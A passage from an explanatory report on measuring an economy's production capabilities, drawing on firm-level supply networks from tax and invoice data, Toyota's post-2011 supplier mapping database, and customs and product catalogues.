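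These 32 firms are mostly in energy, manufacturing and machine repair, and the largest is thousands of times the size of the smallest. The 2016 network also had 32 firms at the top, but only 20 of them were still there a year later. Diem and colleagues suggest that some firms may have found a second supplier or lost market share, though their data cannot confirm this. A separate study, *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021), found a similar pattern without using tax records. Its core had around 50 firms, most of which scored about 21 percent.

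### Which inputs are essential?

The index depends on which inputs a firm cannot run without. A tyre factory, for example, needs rubber but can run for months without consultants. The tax records do not show which inputs are essential, so Diem and colleagues used broad rules. In their main version, they treat goods from farms, mines, factories, utilities and builders as essential to other firms of those kinds. They treat all other inputs as non-essential, so losing one reduces output only in proportion to its cost. They then ran the same network with three other rules.

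| Inputs assumed essential | Firms scoring above 22% | Firms scoring above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 |
| Physical goods, for firms that make physical goods (main version) | 32 | 165 |
| All inputs, for firms that make physical goods | 47 | 258 |
| All inputs, for all firms | 128 | 611 |

The top and bottom rows are deliberate extremes. Under the strictest rule, 66 firms score about 42 percent. With no essential inputs, the group of equally critical firms disappears. A critical core therefore exists only if some inputs are indispensable, which seems safe to assume. But its size and the 23 percent figure depend on a rule that nobody has checked firm by firm. Diem and colleagues regard the index more as a way to rank firms than as a forecast of lost output.

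The main version classes wholesale as a service and therefore as non-essential, so bearings count as essential when a firm buys them from the factory but as non-essential when it buys them from a distributor. Treating every input as essential removes this inconsistency, but it also makes consulting count as essential.

*ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) provides software with more detailed rules, in a 616-by-616 grid of industries drawn from an industry survey. The grid classifies each pairing, in the short run, as essential (nails for a carpenter), non-essential (food for a factory canteen) or having no effect (consulting). A robot economy could drop the last two groups with little loss, so a grid like this is more useful than money values for counting the inputs it needs. The grid still works at the level of industries, and it covers a period too short for machines to wear out.

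### How concentrated is supply?

Suppose the pump maker shifts its bearing orders from equal thirds to 60, 30 and 10 percent. The largest supplier's share rises from 33 to 60 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 0.33 to

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of suppliers with equal shares that would give the same concentration. Here that number is 2.2, although the pump maker has three suppliers. A third measure counts single-supplier links, where a buyer gets all of one input from one firm. In the pump economy, 7 of the 10 links between the original seven firms are single-supplier links: the casing link, the shaft link and all five purchases of steel.

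All three measures depend on how finely the data divide products. If the tax office put casings, shafts and bearings in one class called "machine parts", the pump maker would have five suppliers of a single input. Its largest supplier's share would be 31 percent, its index would be 0.24, and none of its five links would count as single-supplier. It would look better protected, but its production would still stop on the day the shaft maker closed. Diem and colleagues note that single-supplier links become more common as the classes get finer. With 615 classes for the entire economy, tax records probably understate concentration for specialised parts.

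A supplier's share of one buyer's purchases can also differ from its share of the market. Diem and colleagues give the example of a supplier that provides half of a customer's input but has only a tenth of the market. If the supplier's output falls by a fifth, the customer loses 10 percent of its output when no replacement is possible, and 1 percent once the index allows for rival suppliers. The smaller figure is reasonable for steel bar but could be badly wrong for a robot's high-precision reducers, since a maker of ordinary gears cannot supply them.

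### Some 36 links per firm

Nearly every Italian business has had to send its invoices through a central electronic system since 2019. Astuti and Piras (2026), in *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, turned the 2019 invoices into one of the largest networks yet observed, with 1.64 million firms and 59 million links. The network leaves out consumers, public bodies and sole traders, which reduces the value of the recorded sales by more than a third. The average firm has 36 suppliers and 36 customers. These averages are equal because each link joins one supplier to one customer.

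| Network | Firms | Links | Links per firm | What the source records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2019 | 1,642,731 | 59,071,160 | 36.0 | all invoices |
| Hungary, 2021 | 493,616 | 18,710,235 | 37.9 | almost all sales |
| Ecuador, 2015 | 86,345 | 3,372,929 | 39.1 | all sales |
| Belgium, 2014 | 321,824 | 8,900,000 | 27.7 | sales above €250 a year |
| Estonia, 2019 | 103,742 | 856,508 | 8.3 | disputed |
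| Japan, 2022–24 | 629,098 | 4,247,020 | 6.8 | partners named in credit reports |

Italy, Hungary and Ecuador differ in size and wealth but have nearly the same number of links per firm. The outliers seem to result from how the data were gathered. Astuti and Piras list Estonia as having no threshold, but according to Bacilieri and colleagues, Estonian firms need not report partners below €1,000 a month, which would explain much of the gap. The Japanese figures come from the credit-report data that Nakatani and Aoki used, in which even the amounts are estimates. The clearest example is Hungary, where the largest connected part of Diem and colleagues' network for 2017 has 2.6 links per firm, against 37.9 in 2021. The number rose because the tax office began to record small deals and because the later figure includes the occasional trades that the 90-day rule had removed.

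The number of trading partners varies enormously between firms. In complete networks, the share of firms with more than k customers falls roughly as k^(−1.5) once k is large, while for suppliers it falls as k^(−2.5). Each doubling of k therefore cuts the share of firms by a factor of 2.8 on the customer side and 5.7 on the supplier side. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. The most connected sellers have tens of thousands of customers, while the largest buyers have thousands of suppliers. This gives a useful ceiling for breadth, since even the biggest firm in a national economy buys directly from perhaps ten thousand others, including service providers such as caterers and lawyers.

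Ignoring the direction of trade, two randomly chosen firms are on average 2.9 links apart in Hungary, 2.8 in Ecuador and fewer than 4 in Italy. Again the threshold matters, since the Hungarian figure was 4.8 in 2015. These averages don't measure depth, because the shortest path between two firms may not follow the stages of production. A steel mill and a bakery, for example, may be connected only through the power company that supplies both. In the American industry table, which has only 417 sectors, the average path is about 4, longer than in networks with hundreds of thousands of firms. Bacilieri and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from accounting conventions, such as the removal of goods that wholesalers buy for resale.

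### Reconstructing the American network

Since the United States has no VAT records, economists have tried to infer its network. In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) generate a network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links from BEA's table of what industries buy from each other and official counts of firms by size and industry. They have no data on purchases between individual firms, so they infer every link and the amount traded across it.

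The first stage determines which firms trade with each other. The program gives each possible pair a probability that rises with the size of both firms and with the flow between their industries. It then makes a random draw for each of about 42 trillion ordered pairs, and adds links where needed so that every firm has at least two suppliers and money can flow from any firm to any other. In the second stage, the program sets the amounts traded to minimise the sum of their squares while staying close to the known firm sizes and industry totals. This spreads each firm's spending as evenly over its suppliers as those totals allow.

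A separate setting controls the network's density, so the average of 53 links per firm and the total of 340 million are closer to assumptions than findings. Agreement with BEA's table proves little because the calculation used that table. Japan provides a better test. The same method gave a tail exponent for customers of 1.2 to 1.5 there, compared with about 1.3 in the observed network. But the method also has a parameter that adjusts how heavy the tail is, so this match is weaker evidence than it would be without that parameter.

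Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, ran a harder test with a related method. They rebuilt Hungary's network from firms' total sales and purchases plus the industry table, then compared it with the real network. The reconstruction matched the flows between industries almost perfectly, but it did not reproduce the distribution of links per firm and gave the wrong systemic risk scores. A reconstruction can evidently match every industry total and still fail to identify the critical firms, because many different networks add up to the same table.

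The American reconstruction is more useful for studying the effects of thresholds. Bhattathiripad and Veetil deleted every link worth less than 1 percent of the buyer's spending, in the United States and five other reconstructed economies. This removed 88 to 99 percent of the connections to customers' customers. It also exaggerated systemic risk, by a factor of ten or more for the most critical firms. If real networks behave the same way, Hungary's 23 percent could be too high, since it comes from years with a high threshold. Diem and colleagues corrected part of this bias by scaling down each firm's dependence to allow for unrecorded trade. A missing supplier of grinding wheels would instead bias the estimate downward.

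### Firms are not capabilities

The pump economy has seven firms and about six capabilities, but these numbers are close only by coincidence. If three more companies started making the same bearings, it would have ten firms and no new capabilities. Hungary's 2021 network has about 800 firms for each of the 615 industry classes, and in Italy the largest groups of firms are traders and builders. Most firms repeat capabilities that other firms already have, so half a million is far too high an estimate of the number of capabilities in Hungary.

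It can also be too low. If one company bought all seven firms in the pump economy and merged them, the tax office would see a single firm with no domestic suppliers, and all six capabilities would disappear from the data even if production stayed the same. The Hungarian study has a similar problem because it combines companies under common ownership and assigns each group one product. It also misses the capabilities behind imported parts, even when Hungarian factories depend heavily on them.

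Counting industry classes removes the repetition, but it groups together firms that do different work. In Hungary, 69 firms belong to the class for electronic components. Diem and colleagues compared the 51 with usable records of their inputs and found that 56 percent of pairs had no type of input in common. Two of the larger firms bought from 50 and 49 industries but had only about 20 in common. Thresholds and missing imports probably exaggerate the differences, because a firm with two recorded suppliers will seldom share a type of input with another firm. Still, the class includes both resistor makers and chip makers, whose work requires different abilities.

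The systemic risk index measures dependence on individual firms, so it does not solve the problem. One bearing maker scores only 14.3 percent, mostly because the other two can partly replace it. Closing all three together cuts the economy's output by 68 percent, which is a fairer measure of how much the economy needs bearings. Devetak and Klimek's software can close any set of firms together, so researchers could shut down whole industry classes and see which ones the rest of the economy cannot do without. Testing a capability such as precision grinding would mean closing every firm that grinds, including the shaft maker and any carmaker with its own grinding shop, but VAT returns do not identify those firms.

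## Toyota's supplier map after the 2011 earthquake

Tax records show that one firm paid another, but they rarely show what for. A carmaker that has lost a supplier needs to know which part has stopped arriving, which plant made it and where its materials came from. When an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011, Toyota could not answer these questions for most of its supply network. It has since built a database that traces parts back through as many as ten tiers. The database measures depth directly, whereas an input-output table averages by money and so turns ten tiers into two.

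### Looking for 500 parts

Most of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants were far from the disaster area and undamaged, but all of them closed for two weeks because parts were missing or because nobody knew which parts would be. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reports that Toyota took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to obtain. The number still missing fell to 150 in April and 30 in May. Toyota's Japanese output in April was 78 percent lower than a year earlier, and recovery took about three months.

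Toyota dealt with its direct suppliers. According to a spokesperson quoted in Williams's *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*, the company had no information past tier two, so its direct suppliers had to spend a lot of time checking for damage. Barrett's *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (2021) describes managers in a war room making many phone calls and sticking the answers on the walls on Post-it notes. Some of the missing parts came from small companies. Fujikura Rubber, which had 1,333 employees, became well known in Japan that spring because some Toyota cars used its rubber parts.

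### What one record holds

Toyota named the database RESCUE, for Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency, and asked its direct suppliers to provide the data. For each item made at tier two and beyond, they collect the names of the manufacturer and production site, and the site's address. After a factory fire, Toyota looks up the company or the site. After an earthquake or typhoon, it searches by city or prefecture to find the suppliers and items at risk. Toyota says it can now assess a disaster's impact on its suppliers in half a day, compared with about two weeks in 2011.

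*Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*, a 2019 Japan Times article reproduced by Science & Technology Office Tokyo, uses car lights as an example. The diagram for a lamp shows who supplies the lens, who treats its surface, who makes the resin, paint and additives, and where their plants are. A Toyota spokesperson told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2021 that the data even cover the lubricants used on a headlamp's rubber pieces.

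Suppose the headlamp maker buys lenses from a moulding firm, which buys resin from a chemical company, which buys an additive from another chemical company. The additive maker is then in tier four. An input-output table would show only that the chemical industry sells to itself and to plastics makers. Tax records like Hungary's would show a payment between the two chemical companies, but not that the additive ends up in a headlamp.

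### From 500 parts to 400,000 entries

The published figures for Toyota's map are counts of different things. In the table below, the first figure comes from Matsuo and the next two from a Reuters story in The Japan Times. The 2012 figure is from Automotive Logistics, and the 2015 figures are from the newspaper Nikkei, as reported in Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan*. The last is from the 2019 article.

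| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 500 | parts that would be hard to obtain |
| After the earthquake | over 1,200 | parts and materials that a future disaster might affect |
| After the earthquake | 500 | items for which Toyota made secure supply a priority |
| March 2012 | 1,500 | sites, traced through about half of 500 direct suppliers |
| 2015 | 4,000 | "essential" components |
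| 2015 | 13,000 | suppliers in Japan, as far as the tenth tier |
| 2015 | 30,000 | production sites |
| 2019 | 400,000 | entries, which the article calls "parts suppliers" |

The 400,000 figure cannot be a count of suppliers, because it would be more than a third of the 1.07 million firms, in every line of business, in the Japanese network described earlier. The best source is *Conclusion and Practical Implications* (2019) by Fujimoto, a University of Tokyo economist who studied Toyota's recovery from several disasters. *Conclusion and Practical Implications* gives 13,000 suppliers and 30,000 sites for about 4,000 items, which make up nearly all of Toyota's parts. Each record links an item to a company and a site, so the 400,000 are most likely such records, about 13 per site. No published account confirms this. If it is correct, each item has about 100 records on average, although the figures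 for items and records are four years apart.

The number of at-risk parts is also uncertain. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Toyota listed about 1,500 parts for which it needed alternatives or stockpiles, while Reuters reports 500. The two lists may have different cut-offs, but neither outlet explains how Toyota compiled them.

The number of parts in a car depends on what counts as a single part. A headlamp can be one of Toyota's 4,000 items and still contain dozens of parts. The 2019 article gives 30,000 parts for a car, while Brintrup and Ledwoch, in *Supply network science*, give 15,000 to 20,000.

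### Why suppliers keep their sources secret

As of March 2012, half of Toyota's direct suppliers had refused to name their own suppliers because they feared that disclosure would weaken their competitive position. The count of 1,500 sites excludes these companies, and Toyota had to accept their assurance that they could restore production within two weeks of a disaster.

The suppliers had commercial reasons to be cautious. Brintrup and Ledwoch explain that a customer who learns where a supplier buys its parts may bypass the supplier or bargain harder, and the information may reach competitors. Requiring disclosure by contract tends to fail, partly because the buyer cannot check what suppliers report.

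Toyota promised to use the data only for disaster planning and never in price negotiations. Fujimoto reports that most of the lower-tier suppliers took part voluntarily, without any contract with Toyota, and attributes this to trust between the firms. Many of them had not known that their products went into Toyota cars. They could now expect Toyota's help after a disaster. Trust is probably only part of the explanation, because a direct supplier that depends on Toyota's orders has good reason to cooperate and to press its own suppliers to do the same.

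Outsiders cannot check the result, because only Toyota has access to RESCUE. In March 2021 a European consortium led by BMW and the software company SAP founded Catena-X, which aims to build a similar database that all its member carmakers can use. Catena-X has to decide who owns the data and who may see them, questions Toyota could largely avoid by keeping its map private.

### Many branches, one plant

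In 2011 Toyota found that some branches of its supplier network met again further down. Fujimoto calls this shape a diamond, because the network widens below the carmaker and then narrows to a single critical supplier in a low tier. The steel mill in the pump economy, which supplies all five parts makers, is at the bottom of a small diamond. Carmakers had pictured their suppliers as a pyramid, with more firms in each tier below the carmaker. In a pyramid, buying a part from two or three direct suppliers protects against the loss of any one of them.

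The most damaging case involved microcontrollers, small chips that control functions such as fuel injection and braking. A car of that time used about 50 or more. Matsuo found that all of Toyota's direct suppliers of control systems bought the same microcontrollers from one Renesas Electronics factory, at Naka, which the earthquake wrecked. Toyota had looked less dependent on one company because it had cut the share of its control systems that it bought from Denso from 74 percent in 1992 to 43.6 percent in 2007. Honda bought from three direct suppliers, which also relied on Naka.

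A diamond can cancel nearly all the protection of having several suppliers. Suppose three makers of control units each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing their plant. All three would fail in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If all three buy chips from one plant that also has a 2 percent chance per year of failing, the carmaker loses its whole supply of control units about once in 50 years.

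Fujimoto gives three reasons why diamonds form. Demand for a customised part may be too small to support two makers, special equipment may be so expensive that a single plant has to serve the whole market, and compact, valuable parts are cheap to ship from one factory. None of these means that only one company can make the part, so having a single supplier is weak evidence that a part requires a rare capability. According to the 2019 article, Toyota later found alternative sources for most of its parts, though not for some that need complex processing, such as semiconductors.

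### Fujimoto's four tests

Fujimoto proposes four tests for finding weak points before a disaster. Dependence means supply comes from one firm or site. Invisibility means the buyer does not know who the supplier is or what state it is in. Non-substitutability means only one supplier has the necessary know-how. Non-portability means the information needed to make the part is tied to particular equipment and hard to move elsewhere.

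The loss of the Naka plant can be compared with a 1997 fire that destroyed a production line at Aisin Seiki, a direct supplier that made most of Toyota's supply of several brake parts.

| Test | Aisin's brake parts, 1997 | Renesas's microcontrollers, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | one plant made 80 to 90 percent | one plant supplied all the direct suppliers |
| Invisibility | low: Aisin was a direct supplier | high: Renesas could be in the fourth or fifth tier |
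| Non-substitutability | low: other suppliers made the parts | high: few firms met the quality standard |
| Non-portability | low: Aisin sent out drawings and tools | high: chip designs had to be adjusted to each plant |
| Time to recover | 6 days to normal operations | about 3 months to restart production |

Dependence was severe in both cases, and recovery times differed mainly because the cases differed on the last two tests. After the Aisin fire, skilled workers at other firms read the original drawings and reproduced the parts on general-purpose machines. Invisibility was probably less important for the chips than the table suggests. Matsuo finds it hard to believe that nobody at Toyota knew about the reliance on Renesas, and says that Denso, at least, must have recognised it.

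Carmakers required fewer than one defective microcontroller in a million, compared with about 200 in a million for consumer chips. Software that suppliers wrote for one maker's chip would not run unchanged on another's, and chips with the same functions could respond at different speeds. Customers had also certified individual production lines, so Renesas could not easily change the equipment or the process. Even its own plants were not interchangeable, because those inherited from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC had developed different methods for similar work. Renesas still managed to move about half of the products to other sites in Japan.

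Fujimoto designed the portability test for disaster planning, but it is also useful for counting capabilities. Parts made on programmable machine tools are easy to move because another shop can run the same program. Moulds and dies can go to another press. Special-purpose machines are harder to replace because they are designed for a specific part, and precision chemicals may take a long time to adjust to new equipment. If one shop can quickly take over another's work with only the drawings, the two have the same capability, however different their products are. By that standard, machining Aisin's brake parts was the same capability as machining other car parts, while making Renesas's chips was distinct from most other manufacturing.

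The number of capabilities found this way depends on how long the new shop has to learn. Far more look irreplaceable if it has a week than if it has two years. Disasters also test only the parts whose supply they interrupt, so they cannot produce a full list.

### Three tiers or ten?

Researchers without access to RESCUE have mapped Toyota's network from MarkLines, a commercial database of the car industry. In *The Structure of the Toyota Supply Network* (2014), Kito, Brintrup and colleagues found that the network differed widely from the simplified models in earlier work and contained smaller networks based on product type, location and business ties. The review *Network Science approach to Modelling Emergence and Topological Robustness of Supply Networks* (2018) reports that the network's tiers form a barrel, not a pyramid. The network also has highly connected hubs, but the number of connections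 per firm does not follow the power law that many models assume. Kito and colleagues found many sales between firms in the same tier, which Feld and Barthelemy cite as evidence that the boundaries between tiers are fuzzy.

The barrel shape fits Fujimoto's account, since a network that narrows upstream may have diamonds in it, but missing data could also produce that shape. In *How does the position of firms in the supply chain affect their performance?*, Arora and Brintrup used MarkLines in 2015 to trace Toyota's suppliers until they found no further tier. They found 2,120 firms, less than a sixth of the number of suppliers in RESCUE, and 4,756 links between them. Firms in the MarkLines database describe themselves at least partly as makers of car products, so it leaves out suppliers of raw materials and electronics. The upstream end therefore looks narrow whether or not it is, and a chip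 plant like Naka could be missing.

Kito and colleagues' network is three tiers deep, compared with ten in RESCUE. Part of the gap comes from the definition of a tier. Brintrup and Ledwoch place each firm by its shortest path to the carmaker, so a resin company four steps up the supply chain from a headlamp counts as tier one if it also sells one product directly to Toyota. A map that follows each item separately can record both positions. Toyota has not published how it counts tiers, but the records it describes would allow this.

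Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, tested whether item-level information matters, and by how much. They built a global network from MarkLines with about 77,000 firms, 197,000 links and 41,098 product names, and simulated what happens when a major supplier fails and its customers look for a replacement. Under a loose rule, any firm that shared a product with the failed supplier could replace it, which gave the typical lost input about 31,000 candidates. When a stricter rule required candidates to make something with a name similar to the lost product's, the failures spread to four or five times as many firms.

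The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 6 percent of the links named a product, so Rolf and colleagues had to infer the rest, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.2 to 18. Suppliers of products with similar names can also have different abilities, since one may make standard bearings and another bearings ground to a micrometre. Even so, the product information helped to find critical firms. Of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage in the simulation, 20 could be identified from the pattern of links alone, and 32 when substitutability was added. RESCUE holds such product data for real purchases, but only Toyota can use them.

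### The chip shortage of 2021

A worldwide chip shortage tested Toyota's planning as car production recovered from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. After 2011, Toyota had required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long new ones took to arrive. It kept production largely on target until May 2021, even though a fire in March had stopped production at the same Renesas plant that the earthquake had wrecked. Barrett reports that closures caused by the shortage were expected to reduce Toyota's output in Japan by 20,000 vehicles, less than 1 percent of a year's production there. General Motors cut production by 278,000 vehicles through May.

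It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the map. Toyota's spokesperson told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company's contacts with lower-tier suppliers had alerted it early to the need for stockpiles. The people Reuters interviewed also credited Toyota's knowledge of chips, which it had designed and made itself for three decades. The success came directly from the stockpiles, which a carmaker could have built after 2011 without tracing every headlamp back to its additives.

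Nissan also had a supplier map, a database that identifies suppliers in an earthquake zone, including those in distant tiers, along with the parts they make and the car models affected. It keeps a separate list of suppliers that are both hard to replace and exposed to strong earthquakes. But in 2021 Nissan's chief operating officer, Ashwani Gupta, told Bloomberg Businessweek that carmakers often do not know the risks in tiers three and four. Nissan and Honda together expected to sell 250,000 fewer cars through March, largely because of the shortage.

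Toyota's protection failed in August. SupplyChainBrain's *Toyota Cuts Shows Covid Ravaging Even Best Supply Planners* (2021) reports that Toyota cut its September production plan by 40 percent and announced stoppages at 14 Japanese plants. Covid outbreaks and lockdowns had hit its suppliers in South-East Asia, and chips were only part of the problem. According to Fujimoto, RESCUE mostly covered domestic suppliers, which may have made these risks harder to see. But a fuller map would not have reopened the factories, and alternative suppliers offer little protection when many regions close at once.

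Japanese carmakers have since begun to pool some data. Car Dealership Guy, citing Nikkei, reported in January 2026 that Toyota, Honda and the Japan Auto Parts Industries Association were leading a scheme with about 20 suppliers, including Renesas, Rohm and Infineon. Chipmakers will register each product's specifications, origin and production start date. A centre in Tokyo will run the system and use a blockchain to stop information leaking to other carmakers.

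Chipmakers will enter the data themselves, so the information will not have to pass through several tiers of suppliers that have reasons to withhold it. Organisers expect the scheme to cover 80 to 90 percent of the chips that Japanese carmakers use, but it excludes Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 a dispute between the Dutch government and Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, interrupted chip shipments and forced Honda and Nissan to cut production. The uncovered 10 to 20 percent could therefore include chips that carmakers need to keep production running.

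### Parts without their machines

RESCUE is less informative about breadth than depth. It covers goods supplied to one buyer, mostly in one country, and a robot economy would also have to make products that never go into a car. The network also changes as cars change, since electric models need different parts from petrol ones.

Like counts of firms in tax records, the counts of 13,000 suppliers and 4,000 components don't measure capabilities. Product ranges can grow for reasons that have little to do with technology. Renesas sold about 100,000 products, compared with about 40,000 for foreign rivals of similar size, partly because it had kept the product ranges of its three parent companies.

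Toyota's lists of vulnerable parts come closer, since they include items that are hard to replace. By March 2012 Toyota had found about 300 single-source suppliers in at-risk locations, which together made almost 1,000 parts. These figures overcount because many of the parts later turned out to have possible alternative makers. They also leave out abilities that every car depends on, such as stamping steel, because the lists cover only rare ones.

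The most serious gap for a robot economy is production equipment. Toyota describes RESCUE as a record of parts and materials, and published accounts do not mention the moulding machine that shapes a headlamp's lens or the firm that built it. Omitting equipment is reasonable for disaster planning, since a working machine can run for years without a replacement. But after a disaster, a manufacturer may need equipment makers that a map of parts and materials leaves out. The earthquake destroyed or damaged hundreds of precision machines at the Naka chip plant. Companies from the car, electronics, construction and chip-equipment industries sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair the plant, which cut the expected time to restart production from six months to three.

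## Product catalogues: from 5,000 customs codes to millions of part numbers

Customs schedules are an obvious place to look for the number of distinct things an industrial economy has to make. They include nearly every kind of physical good, while Toyota's database covers parts for one company's cars. They also include the equipment that the database leaves out, such as lathes, furnaces and grinding machines. But the totals in the main official and commercial lists range from about 4,000 to 18 million.

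| List | Entries | What it covers | Who adds an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODCOM | about 4,000 | industrial products made in the EU | European Commission |
| Harmonized System, 2022 edition | 5,612 | all goods that cross borders | governments, by vote |
| US tariff schedule, ten digits | 19,738 | the same goods, divided more finely | three US agencies |
| McMaster-Carr | over 700,000 | one distributor's industrial supplies | the company |
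| NATO stock numbers | 18 million | items that armed forces keep in stock | national codification bureaux |

The Harmonized System (HS), the international customs classification of traded goods, uses six-digit codes. The first two digits identify the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading, so 84 is machinery, 8482 is ball or roller bearings and 8482.10 is ball bearings. Countries can add their own digits. The American schedule goes to ten, and *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2026) gives the number of codes at six and ten digits in February 2026.

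The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028 with 5,852 six-digit codes. According to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026), the new edition adds 428 codes and deletes 172. Those figures imply that the current edition has 5,596 codes, 16 fewer than the American count.

PRODCOM is the list of products used in the EU's annual survey of industrial production. Eurostat's *Glossary:PRODCOM* (2025) explains that most PRODCOM headings correspond to one or more customs codes. PRODCOM is shorter than the HS mainly because it leaves out farm produce and other non-industrial goods.

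Distributors' lists are much longer because they have a separate entry for each size and grade. Their length also depends on how the company sells. Grainger, an American distributor, offers about 2 million products through its main business and more than 10 million through its website Zoro, where adding an item costs very little. NATO has the longest list, with 18 million active stock numbers covering 48 million part numbers from 4 million sources of supply.

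### Who decides when two goods differ

A new HS code usually begins with a company or trade association that asks its government for one. According to the World Customs Organization's *Amending the HS*, if the government agrees, it sends a proposal to a review committee in Brussels, and a second committee must then approve it by a two-thirds majority. The organisation's council accepts all the changes in a cycle together. A cycle normally takes five years, and countries have another two and a half to object and to change their laws.

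Governments want separate codes for goods they tax, restrict or monitor. The World Customs Organization's *The Harmonized System* (2018) describes the HS as a system for grouping goods, "not a list of goods", because traders deal in many millions of products. It says of the choice of codes, "We name and count what we value, (or worry) about." Codes vary widely in breadth. One covers only vacuum cleaners with a built-in motor of up to 1,500 watts and a dust container of up to 20 litres, while another covers manganese and everything made of it.

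The 2028 changes follow the same logic. Human vaccines will have separate codes for different diseases, and ambulances, dietary supplements and plastic drinking straws will get new codes. Electric toothbrushes get a code because trade in them has grown, according to the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*. Factories already make all of these goods, so the 256 extra codes are not evidence of 256 new capabilities.

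A product can also lose its code if too little of it is traded. In 1999 the threshold for creating or deleting a six-digit code was $20 million of world trade a year, and the European Community proposed raising it to $50 million. The World Customs Organization's *Proposal to Increase the Threshold for the Creation or Deletion of Subheadings* (1999) found that, of roughly 5,100 codes, 377 had fallen below $20 million in 1998 and 931 below $50 million. The codes between the two thresholds included accordions, walking sticks and broaching machines, which cut keyways and other precise internal shapes in metal. Trade volume alone therefore cannot distinguish products a robot economy could do without, such as accordions, from machine tools it may need.

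In the United States, a committee from the trade commission, the customs service and the Census Bureau controls the last two digits. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee*, a proposed category should typically have $1 million in annual trade, and at least three importers or exporters must report shipments in an average month. The three-trader minimum protects commercial secrets, because figures for a category with only one or two traders would reveal their business.

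NATO's bureaux, by contrast, aim to stop armed forces from storing the same part under several names. Under NATO (2017), parts from different manufacturers share one stock number if they are interchangeable, even if they were made by different methods. But parts that inspectors have picked from a normal production run because they meet a tighter tolerance can have a separate number from others made on the same machine on the same day.

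### One bearing, many codes

Rolling bearings show how much these lists differ. A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft on balls or rollers between two steel rings, and nearly every machine with a motor contains some. The HS has six codes for complete bearings, classed by the shape of the balls or rollers, and two for parts. AllThatStats' *Ball or roller bearings* shows that PRODCOM also has six headings for complete bearings.

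The American schedule divides the same eight HS codes into 56 lines, which Treayo's *Ball or roller bearings* reproduces. Twelve of the 56 specify a diameter. A 6205, in the numbering that most makers use, is a ball bearing with a 25-millimetre bore and an outside diameter of 52 millimetres. The next size up, the 6206, has an outside diameter of 62 millimetres. The American schedule has one line for single-row ball bearings of more than 30 and up to 52 millimetres, and another for those of more than 52 and up to 100. The two sizes therefore have different codes, although one factory can make both with the same processes.

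Customs codes hardly distinguish bearings by precision. One code covers unground bearings, but no code separates ordinary ground bearings from those accurate enough for a machine tool spindle. A 6205 bearing of either grade has the same American code. A count of capabilities should give more weight to precision than to size, since fine grinding is much harder to acquire than the ability to make a ring 10 millimetres wider.

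A maker's catalogue records size and precision, and this is why it runs to many thousands of entries. Suppose a company offers ball bearings in 20 bores, with three outside diameters for each bore, three kinds of seal, four internal clearances and three grades of precision. If customers can combine these freely, the catalogue has

20 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 bearings.

Even if every option on the list needed an ability of its own, the company would need at most

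20 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 33 abilities

beyond those common to all its bearings. Catalogue entries multiply, while abilities at most add up. A 21st bore would add 108 entries and probably no new ability, because the same grinding machines can handle it after a change of settings and tooling.

The true number of abilities is probably smaller still. The earlier pump table listed four for bearings: turning, heat treatment, grinding and assembly. A fuller list would add forging and honing for the rings, pressing and lapping for the balls, stamping for the cage that keeps the balls apart, moulding for rubber seals, blending for grease, and fine measurement. That makes about a dozen, not counting those needed to make the steel and rubber.

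Some unusual bearings would lengthen the list. Ceramic balls need powder pressing and sintering, and the bearings of a large wind turbine need rings several metres across, which few machines can roll and grind. Counting micrometre grinding separately from ordinary grinding would add another entry. These additions might double the dozen, but the total would still be far below 2,160.

The imaginary catalogue has 180 entries for each of its dozen abilities, but this ratio is a poor guide to other catalogues because it depends on how many bores and seals the maker chooses to offer. Dividing NATO's 18 million stock numbers by 180 would give 100,000 capabilities, and that figure would count grinding again for gears, shafts, valves and every other product that needs it. Adding up Schetter and colleagues' occupations industry by industry had the same problem of repeated counting.

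### Why the count keeps growing

The American tariff schedule shows how a product count can rise while the goods stay much the same. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *The 2023 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2023) lists 19,378 ten-digit lines. By February 2026 there were 360 more, but the six-digit and eight-digit counts had not changed, because the 484(f) committee had only divided some categories further. In January 2025, for example, it listed separate lines for ranunculus, scabiosa and campanula among cut flowers, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*.

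Products can be divided ever more finely, with no obvious level at which to stop. Two bearings with the same catalogue number can differ in noise, steel cleanliness or expected life, and a demanding customer may treat each difference as a separate product. If engineers recorded every bearing's exact dimensions, each one would be unique. The purpose of the count has to determine where to stop. Customs officers classify products to charge duty and control goods, while a storekeeper needs to know whether one part can replace another in use.

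A robot economy would need a rule based on production that counts two goods as one if the same machines and skills can make both. Fujimoto's portability test, based on how easily another plant can take over the work, comes close to this, but none of the lists uses it.

NATO's item names are somewhat closer to such a rule than its stock numbers. Each name covers a family of similar items in all their sizes, and NATO has about 45,000 approved names, roughly one for every 400 stock numbers. But the names describe what an item is, and one factory can make items with many different names.

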